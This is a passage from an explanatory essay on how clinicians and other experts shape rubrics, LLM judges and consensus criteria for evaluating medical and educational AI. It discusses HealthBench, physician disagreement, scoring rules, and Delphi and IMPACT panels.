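The edits in the third step came from disagreements between the experts and the judge. The study describes these disagreements only in general terms, so here is an invented example using the ibuprofen rubric. Criterion 2 requires a warning that taking lisinopril and ibuprofen together can harm the kidneys. One answer reads, "This combination can occasionally affect the kidneys, but most people have no trouble." The judge passes it because it mentions the risk. A pharmacist fails it because a patient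 would take it as permission to use both drugs. The group adds to the criterion that mentioning the risk doesn't count if the answer also plays it down, and the judge now fails the answer.

This edit could make the judge wrongly fail an answer that clearly warns the patient and then adds, correctly, that a single tablet is unlikely to do harm. *RubricWorld* (2026) describes a system that checks for such errors by counting both the scores an edit corrects and the correct scores it makes wrong. The system accepts an edit only after testing it on answers that were not used to choose it.

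The educators could not run such a test because they were editing a document and could not rerun the judge. The study gives this as the reason they made only minor edits. Lack of time could also explain it, or the draft may have been better than the developers thought.

Other research suggests that experts' input can make an LLM judge considerably more accurate. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, cites a study of medical question answering in which a judge's average error was 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3. Adding examples that experts had marked reduced the error to 0.94, and adding scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), putting concrete examples into criteria improved agreement between an LLM judge and people by 2 to 4%, but having a model expand the wording reduced it by 15 to 20%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying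 rubrics without human ratings made judges agree more with one another but not with people. A team therefore needs some of the experts' own ratings to tell whether new wording has helped.

### Keeping the criteria that separate models

The developers asked experts to rate the chatbot's conversations so that they could compare these ratings with the judge's. Experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason. This proved too tedious, so the developers took over, believing that the workshops had taught them how experts would apply the criteria. They also changed the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to those of the experts and developers, which means the judge was adjusted partly to match the developers' idea of what an expert would say.

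This kind of substitution may work better in some fields than in others. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge using four clearly defined categories matched physicians on 93.1% of patients' questions about surgery. But in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), a judge agreed less with dietitians than with mental health experts on most of the qualities they rated, including accuracy.

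The developers also decided which criteria mattered. They were comparing their chatbot with a standard GPT model, and the technical lead said that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, "maybe that criterion is not important". They would then try another criterion to see whether it showed a difference between the two models.

This rule makes sense for ranking two models, because a criterion that both always meet adds the same points to each score and can't change which model is ahead. The team also guided further training with criteria that exposed weaknesses, which presumably helped the experts too.

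The experts, however, wanted a chatbot that gives good advice, and a criterion that every model meets can still be essential for that. In the ibuprofen rubric, criterion 5 penalises an answer that tells the patient to stop lisinopril without consulting the prescriber. Good models will rarely do this, so the rule would remove the criterion, and the score would then not drop if a later version started doing it. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) found that scores for clinical notes bunched near the maximum as the notes improved, but still recommends automated scoring at that stage to catch small declines in quality.

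A criterion that both models always fail doesn't help choose between them either. But if neither model ever asks about kidney disease (criterion 4), that may be the most useful thing a clinician could tell the developers. The technical lead mentioned only perfect scores, so the team may well have kept criteria like this.

Choosing criteria after seeing the scores can also make chance differences look real. If two models are equally good and each of 20 independent criteria has a 5% chance of showing a clear difference by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that keeps the criteria that separate the models would then keep any that did so by luck.

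Users may not prefer the model that experts rate higher, even when the difference is real. *TeachingCoach* (Molnar, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared another chatbot, which advises university teachers, with a general OpenAI model. Experts rated 200 conversations on a scale from 1 to 3, and the largest gap was in encouraging reflection, where the specialised chatbot scored 2.59 and the general model 1.68. But when 41 instructors tried both, 21 preferred the general model and 13 the specialised one, partly because reflective questions slowed them down. More of them felt they had learned from the specialised chatbot (18 against 13), so the experts' criterion may still have measured something worthwhile. Whether encouraging reflection should count for more than speed depends on the goal, not on the size of the gap.

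For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had evaluated language models in teams. One described a different filter, in which colleagues picked only the requirements "that they think the LLM could correctly do", which left out much of the experts' experience. Half of the ten came from a single teaching-chatbot project, so the interviews can't show how often this happens.

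A team could avoid most of these problems by keeping two sets of criteria. One would cover everything the experts consider essential and stay in use even when every model passes. The other would contain criteria that help compare models, and the developers could change it freely. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement. The study also doesn't describe experts approving the developers' choices.

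### Fatigue and unfamiliar tasks

Fatigue affected the experts' work on training data as well as their ratings. One expert, who could manage only two or three conversations at a time, said the simulator's problems started to repeat. This expert looked for more unusual problems to stay interested and thought speaking would be less tiring than typing. *Building Scaffolding Dialogue Data with LLM-Simulated Novices* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts who used a similar simulator found it engaging and helpful for reflection. Both could be true, since a task can be interesting at first and become tiring with repetition.

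The workshops were also tiring because experts had to remember that the judge was evaluating the chatbot while they were evaluating the criteria. They often slipped into saying what they wanted from the chatbot. A participant in *iRULER* (2026), a study of a tool for writing essay rubrics, similarly struggled to think about the rubric and the essay at once and said it "felt like my brain was splitting in two". The educators only began to understand the judge's role properly when they saw sample scores with its explanations.

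Such explanations can be useful in medicine too. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, a model mistook a rare brain infection for HIV-associated dementia, and the judge's explanation was that the model had missed the typical pattern on the MRI scan.

*Key Considerations* recommends that teams teach experts enough about AI to complete the task and also to question the system's goals and the use of an automated judge. It also recommends interactive tools. One educator had asked to be able to change a criterion and immediately see how the judge's ratings changed. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a prototype of such a tool, which rewrites its scoring instructions after each comment from the user and scores every record again. In one example, the user asks it to prioritize patients with poor capillary refill, a sign of poor circulation.

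But faster feedback may not be enough. Chiang and colleagues built a tool that reruns the judge when someone edits a criterion, and gave it to four teaching experts for half an hour. The experts were still unsure which wording changes mattered, and one suspected that rewording made no difference. They had time for only a few rounds of changes, so longer practice might have helped.

### Ownership and consent

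One educator described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though "you're trying to take my job". Most of the experts doubted that a chatbot could replace them, because lecturers need to trust the person they consult about problems that could affect their careers. The worry is still reasonable, since better forecasts reduced the number of allocators at the fashion company described earlier.

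The experts had consented, and according to the study, the team's use of their material was consistent with what was approved. But their advice went into synthetic dialogues and then into training, and each step made it harder to trace the advice to the person who gave it. An expert who has trouble understanding what an LLM judge does may also have trouble understanding what they are agreeing to.

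*Key Considerations* proposes that consent forms state whether the team will use experts' contributions for training, evaluation or deployment. It also suggests licence-style agreements that limit use, for example to research or to one organisation. Experts could receive acknowledgement, authorship or shared rights as well as hourly pay. They could also review synthetic data and later versions of the system at regular checkpoints. The study didn't test any of these proposals.

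The first takes little effort, and a medical team could adopt it at once. Limits on use are harder to enforce after training, because nobody can easily remove one expert's advice from a model. Criteria are simpler to manage if the team uses them only for testing, because each remains a readable sentence that the team can credit to its author or delete. Clinicians' examples may also contain patient details, which a clinician's consent doesn't cover.

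### A sequence for a joint session

The table sets out one way to run a joint session, based on what the educators did, what they asked for and what went wrong. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, in medicine or elsewhere.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team explains in writing how it will use contributions, and agrees who has the final say on criteria | The embedded study recommends the first part; the second is inference |
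| 2 | Each expert writes criteria from sample questions alone, then reads the developers' draft | Experts asked for time to prepare; the order is inference |
| 3 | Developers show one answer with the judge's score and explanation | Observed: this helped experts to understand the judge |
| 4 | The group combines its lists and agrees what the main terms mean | Observed in Chiang and colleagues' group |
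| 5 | Experts grade several answers before they see the judge's scores | Inference |
| 6 | The group compares the grades and looks for the cause of each disagreement | Comparison observed; looking for causes is inference |
| 7 | The group edits a criterion and reruns the judge, on new answers as well as those it discussed | Experts asked for live reruns; using new answers is inference |
| 8 | Experts approve any later removal of a criterion | Inference |

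Chiang and colleagues' group shows why a team should settle in the first step who makes the final decisions. Its four members chose an administrator with the power to accept or reject criteria. Some expected the administrator to make the final decisions, but the administrator saw the role as purely logistical. This mismatch seems to have caused little trouble, probably because the members had few disagreements and generally settled them quickly. When they disagreed over whether criteria names should be descriptive or uniform, for example, they decided that the choice would hardly affect the result and moved on. The same mismatch could cause more trouble between a doctor, a pharmacist and a developer, who might disagree more.

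The second step follows the advice of Szymanski and colleagues to have experts write criteria from the question alone. The educators saw the developers' draft first, which may have limited what they thought of adding. Chiang and colleagues gave their experts ten minutes to write alone, and one participant estimated that one person would have written two or three criteria instead of the group's seven.

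In the fifth step, experts grade first so that the judge's scores don't influence them. The educators saw the scores and the answers together. Dietz, a computer scientist who develops tools for evaluating AI, warns that common designs accidentally anchor experts and lead them to approve a machine's judgement without scrutiny. The effect may not always be large. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a study of kidney disease, the lead researcher rated answers once with a model's draft scores visible and once with them hidden, and the ratings were almost identical (kappa 0.971). But the lead researcher had also written the criteria and the reference answers, and so had firmer views than most experts would bring to a workshop.

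In the sixth step, the group can ask whether the judge misread a clear criterion, whether the wording was vague, or whether people want different things from the model. Rewording should fix vague wording but not a disagreement about what people want. More detailed categories may be hard to use. Chiang and colleagues divided disagreements into five types and had two researchers independently sort 40 proposed changes. The researchers agreed moderately on differences of meaning (alpha 0.48) and of goals (alpha 0.41), but hardly better than chance on the other three types.

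All this would not fit into an hour and a half, which the educators already found too short. A team could do the first two steps by email and spread the next five over two meetings, with time to think in between. With six experts and 90-minute meetings, the meetings alone would take 18 hours of expert time, twice what the chatbot team used.

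## HealthBench: criteria from 262 physicians and how far they agree

Meetings like these suit six experts, but OpenAI wanted criteria from hundreds of physicians. Its HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria. *TheraAgent* (2026), which used some of the conversations to test a treatment-planning system, reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries contributed over a year.

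According to the comparison in *ClinConsensus*, language models generated most of the conversations. The physicians then wrote the rubrics, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The criteria cover communication, instruction-following, accuracy, understanding of context and completeness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, applies the criteria, and scoring works as in the ibuprofen example.

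OpenAI published three versions of the benchmark.

| Version | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All 5,000 conversations with their rubrics | To track overall progress |
| Consensus | 34 broad criteria, used only where a majority of several physicians agreed that they applied | To give a result that doctors can trust |
| Hard | Conversations on which models from several companies did worst | To leave room for improvement |

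Requiring a majority removes one physician's mistakes, but it can also remove a point that only a specialist would notice. A kidney specialist might be the only one of three physicians who wants the model to ask about diuretics in the ibuprofen conversation. That criterion could appear in the full version but not in the Consensus version.

### Judging cases instead of writing a specification

Karan Singhal, first author of the Med-PaLM study, now leads OpenAI's work on health. In *Universal Medical Intelligence*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explains why OpenAI did not simply write a specification from first principles. A specification, which sets out what a model should say in each situation, is easy to explain, but one or two people cannot foresee every situation. Singhal points out that "do no harm" doesn't determine what a model should do in most of them.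 He wants to draw on hundreds of experts to get from broad principles to specific situations.

The experiments on criteria drift support him on this. In the ibuprofen conversation, "do no harm" is compatible both with asking about kidney disease first and with giving the warning straight away. A physician who reads the conversation can choose between the two responses, even if she would never have thought to write a general rule about it.

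However, physicians' judgements about individual cases can contradict each other. One physician might award 6 points for asking a question before giving advice, and another might deduct points in a similar conversation because the question delays the advice. A critic could find this contradiction in a written specification by reading a few pages, but it is much harder to find among 48,562 criteria. The overall score then averages the two policies, although nobody decided that it should. OpenAI also maintains a written specification, the Model Spec, so its physicians' judgements supplement general rules rather than replace them.

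Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Singhal, raised another difficulty. During his son's cancer treatment, he found hospital doctors reluctant to discuss options that made sense but lacked firm evidence. Criteria written by physicians could make a model similarly cautious. Singhal replied that a model can describe three to five possible treatments and explain how limited the evidence is, whereas a doctor might mention only one to keep things simple. This would help patients who want to see every option, but others may find five uncertain options harder to cope with than one recommendation, and physicians can't decide for patients which approach is better.

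### What the physicians decide

Singhal describes three layers of physicians around his team. The last column of the table compares them with the labeller and the co-designer.

| Group | What they do, according to Singhal | Likely place on the range |
|---|---|---|
| Senior advisers | Give informal advice on strategy | Consultants who may influence the goal |
| Wider network | Compare outputs, try to make models fail, report blind spots and test products | Mostly labellers, with more influence when they write criteria or report an unexpected failure |
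| Close advisers | Convey the network's views to researchers and turn them into tests and training data | Closest to co-designers |

Members of the wider network do more than complete set tasks. Singhal says his team constantly asks them for advice on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and that physicians tested ChatGPT for Healthcare in nine waves over six months. Still, much of the work must resemble labelling. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses by June 2026, or roughly 2,700 each if there were about 260 physicians.

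The same announcement says that this feedback "becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria", but not who converts it. Whoever does so has considerable power, because they decide which comments to keep and how to settle disagreements between physicians. The close advisers are co-designers if they do this work and can overrule the researchers, but consultants if they only summarise comments and leave the decisions to the researchers.

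Outsiders can read the published criteria and analyse the anonymised grades, but they can't read the Slack discussions, see which criteria were rejected, or find out whether a physician has ever changed a goal or delayed a release. Singhal runs the arrangement, and although he has no obvious reason to misdescribe it, his description doesn't give the size of each group. An independent observer, like Szymanski in the teaching-chatbot team, could have recorded what happened when physicians and researchers disagreed.

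### Defining a good answer to someone in distress

OpenAI describes its work on mental health in more detail in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which covers three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. For each area, the company wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe such conversations and set out which model behaviour it does and does not want.

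OpenAI's process has five steps. It maps the possible harms, begins to measure them, has outside mental health and safety experts review its definitions and policies, changes the model, and continues measuring. The experts' formal review therefore comes after OpenAI has drafted its definitions, much as the educators edited criteria that developers had already written.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners each did one or more of four tasks: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating responses for safety and giving general guidance. The guidance and ideal responses could have changed the taxonomies considerably, but the announcement gives no example of a change that clinicians prompted.

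Who writes the definition matters especially for emotional reliance. The taxonomy has to separate healthy use from attachment that harms a person's relationships or obligations, and a company whose product people use every day has a commercial interest in where that line falls. The announcement summarises the taxonomies but doesn't reproduce them, so readers can't check where the line was drawn.

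Clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but how reliable the judgments were depends on how common desirable responses were. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if clinicians approved half of the responses, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved 80%.

Clinicians might disagree about one of OpenAI's sample conversations, in which a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model replies that no aircraft can do this, then suggests ways to calm down. Although both would want the user to be safe, one psychiatrist might approve of the clear statement and another might worry that contradicting the belief so early would end the conversation. A group could settle on a rule for the model by vote, but evidence about how users respond would be a better basis for it.

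In the same project, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found that a new GPT-5 model gave 39 to 52% fewer undesired ones than GPT-4o. Random disagreement between clinicians would not normally produce a gap like this, because it would affect both models' ratings. The result shows that the new model met the standard more often, but it doesn't show that the standard was right.

OpenAI has since extended the work. *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes changes that help the model notice risk building over time, and *Update on mental health related work* mentions tests that simulate long conversations. A reply can be acceptable on its own but harmful as the fortieth in a series, so clinicians who rate single replies may miss the problem.

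### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined disagreement more closely using 60,896 published judgements by 186 of the physicians. Each judgement was a physician's decision on whether an answer met one of the 34 consensus criteria. The study defines a "case" as one answer to one conversation, judged on one criterion. Graders disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders.

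Because physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgements, the observed agreement of 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the met or not-met judgements between three sources:

share of a source = variance from that source / total variance

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
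| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else, mostly specific to the case | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means few were consistently strict or lenient. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The share for criteria means answers met some criteria more often than others.

The 81.8% is a share of all variation in the physicians' judgements, not only of their disagreement. It includes variation they agree on, such as when two physicians both mark a criterion as met for a good answer and not met for a bad one. A rough calculation from the disagreement rate suggests that this agreed variation makes up about a quarter of the 81.8%. The rest is disagreement that neither the criterion nor a physician's general strictness can explain.

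Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement directly and found that differences between criteria explained 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method. Criteria with more evaluative wording, such as "appropriate", produced slightly more disagreement, but the wording and length measures together explained only about 1% of it. Rewriting the 34 criteria would therefore probably reduce disagreement less than a team might expect. A badly worded rubric could still benefit more from rewriting, since physicians had already reviewed these criteria.

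Medical specialty also made little difference to how often physicians disagreed. Disagreement was 20.8% in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology, and no two specialties differed clearly after correction for the number of comparisons. Physicians disagreed about as often on cases in their own field as on other cases, but this evidence is weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. Similar rates of disagreement in grading also don't show that an eye specialist and a family doctor would write the same criteria.

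### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The most useful result concerns uncertainty that more information could resolve and uncertainty that it couldn't. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the conversations by this distinction. For example, the model can ask a patient with a headache for their age if they haven't given it, but no answer from the patient will help when trials conflict over the best treatment.

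| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of disagreement were 0.280 / 0.720, or 0.39, for conversations with missing information and 0.132 / 0.868, or 0.15, for conversations with no uncertainty. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of 2.55 that Borgohain and Mariathas report. For genuine medical uncertainty, the ratio was 1.01, or virtually no difference, although a small effect is possible given the margin of error (0.82 to 1.25).

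The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Still, if missing information caused the whole difference and a team could supply it every time, disagreement in these 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, a worthwhile improvement even though most of the disagreement would remain.

However, missing information may not be the only cause. The odds ratio comes directly from the raw percentages, so it does not adjust for physicians applying different criteria to different kinds of conversation. Across the dataset, physicians disagreed most (30.0%) on criteria about seeking context, perhaps because it is harder to judge whether a model asked enough questions than whether it stated a fact.

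### What discussion could settle

Suppose two physicians grade an answer to the ibuprofen question, and the answer mentions kidney damage only briefly. One physician imagines a healthy 40-year-old and passes it, while the other imagines a 78-year-old who takes a diuretic and fails it. If each records only a yes or a no, they may never learn why they disagree, but they would find out in a short conversation.

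They would then have to decide how to handle the vague question. They could add the patient's age and medicines, which would make grading easier but make the test more like an exam. They could also tell graders what to assume, or leave the question vague and require the model to ask for the missing details. The choice depends on whether the test should measure medical advice or the ability to handle incomplete messages, so developers and clinicians would need to make it together.

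The result for genuine medical uncertainty is encouraging for such groups. Physicians who prefer different treatments may still agree that an answer should mention that the evidence is divided, so a group may be able to write usable criteria without first agreeing on which treatment is best.

Discussion would do less to reduce inconsistency within one physician's own grading. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from this inconsistency, but it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Averaging several physicians' grades would reduce this inconsistency more reliably than discussion.

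Differences in risk tolerance fall somewhere in between. A group can agree to fail any answer that plays down kidney damage, and its members can apply that rule even if some think it too strict. Their kappa would rise, but they would still disagree about risk, and it would still be unclear whether the stricter rule is better for patients.

These findings are all about how physicians applied criteria, whereas co-design is mostly about choosing them. Physicians might disagree much more about what belongs in a rubric, but the data don't cover this because the 34 criteria already had majority support.

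### Adding up points or setting a threshold

Even physicians who agree on every judgement can get different rankings, depending on how they combine the judgements. HealthBench adds points, so an answer earns something for each desirable thing it does. *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. Above that, credit rises evenly:

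credit = (criteria met − 9) / 21, or zero if the answer meets fewer than 10

This is meant to prevent answers that miss the main point from earning credit for scattered correct remarks. In the invented example below, two models answer the ibuprofen question and a question about a feverish toddler. Each question has 30 one-point criteria.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, ibuprofen | 12 | 18 |
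| Criteria met, toddler | 12 | 5 |
| Average score, adding points | 40.0% | 38.3% |
| Average credit, threshold rule | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| Answers that meet at least 10 criteria | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

A is slightly ahead when points are added, but B is well ahead under the threshold rule. B's poor answer about the toddler gets no credit under that rule, but its good answer about ibuprofen gets three times as much as either of A's answers. A rule meant to discourage inadequate answers can therefore favour a model that sometimes gives one. A is ahead again if we count the answers that reach the threshold.

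None of these rules is right for every use. A parent who will see only the toddler answer would want A, while a pharmacist who checks every draft and discards the bad ones might prefer B. OpenAI also reports a "worst-of-N" score, which Singhal described in The Cognitive Revolution. It takes the worst result from several attempts at the same question, so it suits people who will act on the first answer they get. Choosing a rule means deciding how much a very good answer can make up for a bad one, and clinicians have as much to contribute to that decision as statisticians.

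The rules also treat dangerous advice differently. HealthBench can deduct points for it, as the ibuprofen rubric did for telling the patient to stop lisinopril. *ClinConsensus* weights all criteria equally and has no penalties, so a response with the same mistake might fail only one criterion. It lists weights and penalties for unsafe advice as future work.

The threshold was based on clinicians' performance. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group graded the answers, which met an average of 10.19 criteria. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have earned no credit. Most of the pool of physicians who wrote and graded these answers were residents, and more experienced doctors might have set a different threshold. The GPT-5.1 judge that grades the models is also stricter than the physician graders. On a common set of answers, it marked 36.9%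 of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

The 11 models ranked in the same order under the threshold rule as under simple averages, but their scores were much lower. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 52.1% to 32.9%. The choice of rule therefore matters more to a hospital that wants to set a pass mark than to a developer who wants to know which model is ahead. A clinic with only a few common types of question might still encounter the kind of reversal in the example, which averages over 2,500 cases can hide.

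### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians' questions instead of the public's. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes its use for consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Doctors wrote the conversations, whereas models had generated most of those in the original HealthBench, so clinicians had more influence over the cases. In about a third of the examples, the doctors were looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural rate, so scores don't measure how well a model does on a typical working day.

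At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Answers by physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. Physicians' answers to the *ClinConsensus* cases also fell far short of physicians' criteria. One explanation is that a rubric includes everything a careful reviewer might want, while a doctor writing to a colleague includes only what seems most useful. The benchmark adjusts scores for length, which should reduce the advantage of long answers but not remove it.

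Rubrics can't be the whole explanation, though. In the comparison that OpenAI published in June 2026, a separate panel of physicians reviewed answers directly and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above those written by physicians. The panel also found that physicians failed to ask for needed context more often than the model did. OpenAI ran both comparisons on its own models. Neither shows whether patients do better, which OpenAI has studied separately with Penda Health's clinics in Kenya.

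By November 2026, the original HealthBench no longer separated models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that combines medical benchmarks into an index, tested eight models on it and dropped it because their scores were too close together. It kept HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases. The models still missed criteria on the original, but to a similar extent, and their scores did not meet the project's separate test for being near the ceiling. The teaching-chatbot developers used the same rule, and it has a similar drawback here, because the index now has no benchmark intended mainly for patients and the public.

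*InclusionMed* also compared the ten highest-ranked models in its index on eight categories of criteria in HealthBench Professional. The models did worst on gathering and clarifying information, with a median point-weighted score of 66.1%. This was the weakest category for seven of the ten, and the best model in it, GPT-6 Astra, scored 74.2%. Singhal says that ChatGPT once almost never asked follow-up questions about health and now does so much more often. But current models still often fail to ask when physicians think they should.

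## Expert panels: setting criteria by formal consensus

Most HealthBench physicians wrote criteria for one conversation at a time, so they did not have to agree on a general list. Researchers who want one list for a whole field of medicine often use a formal consensus method, which is meant to help a group choose its best ideas rather than those of its most senior or confident members.

### How a Delphi study works

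The oldest of these is the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s. Experts rate proposals in repeated rounds and see the group's anonymous feedback between rounds. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (MacFarlane and Zierhut, 2025) describes the usual steps.

1. The researchers choose the experts, typically between 10 and 100, and should decide in advance what will count as consensus.
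2. The experts answer an open question, such as what a good reply should contain. Many teams skip this step and take their list from published studies, which saves time but can miss things that practitioners know and nobody has written down.
3. Each expert rates every item privately in a survey, sometimes with reasons.
4. The researchers send everyone a summary of the ratings or comments, without names.
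5. The experts rate the items again. The rounds end when the group meets the agreed rule or has completed a set number, usually two or three.

The experts don't talk to one another. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* says this keeps them from deferring to colleagues who seem more expert. A resident could vote against a professor's favourite criterion without the professor knowing who it was.

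Anonymity doesn't remove all the pressure to conform. MacFarlane and Zierhut cite evidence that the majority sways the minority in Delphi studies even when the majority is wrong, and that experts tend to lose interest in later rounds and agree just to finish. If the feedback contains only averages, experts who change their minds are more likely to do so because of pressure than persuasion, since they haven't seen any arguments. The result also depends heavily on how the researchers define consensus. When one team applied 25 published definitions to existing Delphi data, the share of items that reached consensus ranged from 0 to 84%.

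### Measuring support for a criterion

Panels often measure support with the item-level content validity index (I-CVI). Each expert rates an item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the index is the share of experts who choose 3 or 4:

I-CVI = (experts who rate the item 3 or 4) / (all experts on the panel)

The usual minimum is 0.78. Suppose ten experts rate criterion 4 of the ibuprofen rubric, which rewards an answer for asking about kidney disease and diuretics.

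| Rating | Experts in round 1 | Experts in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (highly relevant) | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 (not relevant) | 1 | 1 |
| I-CVI | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Between rounds, everyone reads an anonymous comment from a kidney specialist, who explains that adding a diuretic to these two drugs makes kidney injury more likely. Two experts raise their ratings from 2 to 3, and the criterion passes. It would have failed if the panel had required more than 80% agreement, as one of the studies listed by MacFarlane and Zierhut did.

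*Assessment of content validity for a Neonatal Near miss Scale* warns that chance agreement can inflate the index. The correction in *Development and validation of a skin health knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors questionnaire* assumes that each expert is equally likely to call an item relevant or not relevant by chance. Under this assumption, the probability that exactly 8 of 10 experts would call an item relevant is 0.044, and the corrected index is (0.80 − 0.044) / (1 − 0.044), or 0.79. The correction makes little difference for panels of this size or larger.

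A bigger limitation is that the index, like kappa, can't reveal a criterion that nobody proposed.

### IMPACT: a vote on criteria for intensive care

Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, used this index to select criteria for AI advice to clinicians in intensive care units. They chose a consensus method because the field has no gold-standard criteria and because they thought tests alone could not capture clinicians' tacit knowledge.

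The panel had 58 members from 12 countries and regions, 36 of them from Taiwan. Thirty-four were doctors who specialise in intensive care, and nine were information technology academics or engineers. The rest included nurses, pharmacists and physicians who study AI. The panel included no patients or relatives because the framework was meant for clinicians.

A group at National Taiwan University Hospital drafted the criteria in late 2024 from older tools such as DISCERN, a 1999 questionnaire for judging written health information. In October 2025, clinicians, engineers and students discussed the draft at a symposium, and the organisers reworded some items. The international panel then commented on the draft in writing. In December, 42 of the 58 panellists voted in online polls without seeing one another's votes.

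Panellists voted only once, so IMPACT was not a Delphi study. They saw the totals afterwards and could comment, but the eight-person steering committee made the final decisions.

Besides relevance, the panel voted on whether each item was necessary, merely useful or unnecessary. The content validity ratio (CVR) summarises these votes:

CVR = (votes for "necessary" − half the panel) / (half the panel)

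The content validity ratio (CVR) is 0 when exactly half the panel calls an item necessary and 1 when everyone does. To be kept, an item needed an item-level content validity index (I-CVI) of at least 0.80 and "necessary" votes from at least 70% of the panel. With 42 voters, that meant at least 30 votes, or a CVR of (30 − 21) / 21 = 0.43. Skipping an item counted as a vote against it.

All six broad domains passed, with an average of 89.3% "necessary" votes and an average I-CVI of 0.92. Of the 24 more specific subitems, 21 passed, with averages of 85.7% and 0.90.

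| Domain | Subitems in the final version |
|---|---|
| Integration | Clear goals; relevance to the patient; use of evidence; clarity and consistency |
| Mastery | Correct reasoning; openness about uncertainty; ethical standards |
| Precision | Accuracy; up-to-date knowledge; specific recommendations; avoidance of bias |
| Applicability | Practical steps; feasibility; fit with the intensive care setting |
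| Comprehensiveness | The full scenario; all relevant body systems; benefits and harms; the patient's values |
| Timeliness | Recognition of urgency; order of priorities; timing and intervals |

Accuracy was the only subitem that all 42 called necessary. The three that failed were next-step planning (29 votes), mechanistic understanding (28) and alternative options (27). Next-step planning missed by one vote, so a single skipped question could have changed the result. Yeh and colleagues justify the cuts partly by overlap with other subitems. They say next-step planning overlapped with timing and intervals, but timing and intervals was itself among the three surviving subitems with the least support.

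Readers can check all this because the procedure and the votes are public, unlike the discussions in which OpenAI's physicians and researchers settle their criteria. Yeh and colleagues also recounted the votes without the steering committee, whose members had already approved the wording before voting on it. The same three subitems failed, and two that had passed the first count dropped to an I-CVI of 0.79, just under the threshold.

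Clinicians and technical staff had less chance to deliberate together than the size of the panel suggests. They deliberated at the symposium, but most of those present were from Taiwan, and the international panel sent its comments in writing. The panel's information pack contained the draft, a summary of the older tools and an explanation of the voting method, but apparently no model outputs. Some members may have seen outputs at the symposium or in their own work. The rest had to predict a model's failures, which people find hard to do before they read its answers.

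The wording that won so much support is also very general. Suppose a model recommends the standard volume of intravenous fluid for a patient with septic shock and a failing heart. Two intensivists who both voted for "accuracy" and "relevance to the patient" could still disagree about this answer. One might call it accurate because it follows the guideline, and the other might call it dangerous because this patient's heart can't cope with that much fluid.

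Yeh and colleagues have since written five finer indicators for each subitem, with descriptions of what earns each score. Eight clinicians used them to grade AI reports on intensive care cases and reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.836, which Yeh and colleagues call good. An ICC can measure the reliability of one grader's scores or of a group's average. If this one is for the average of all eight, the figure for a single clinician would be only about 0.39. The panel had voted on the domains and subitems but not on these indicators, which are more usable and were written by a smaller group.

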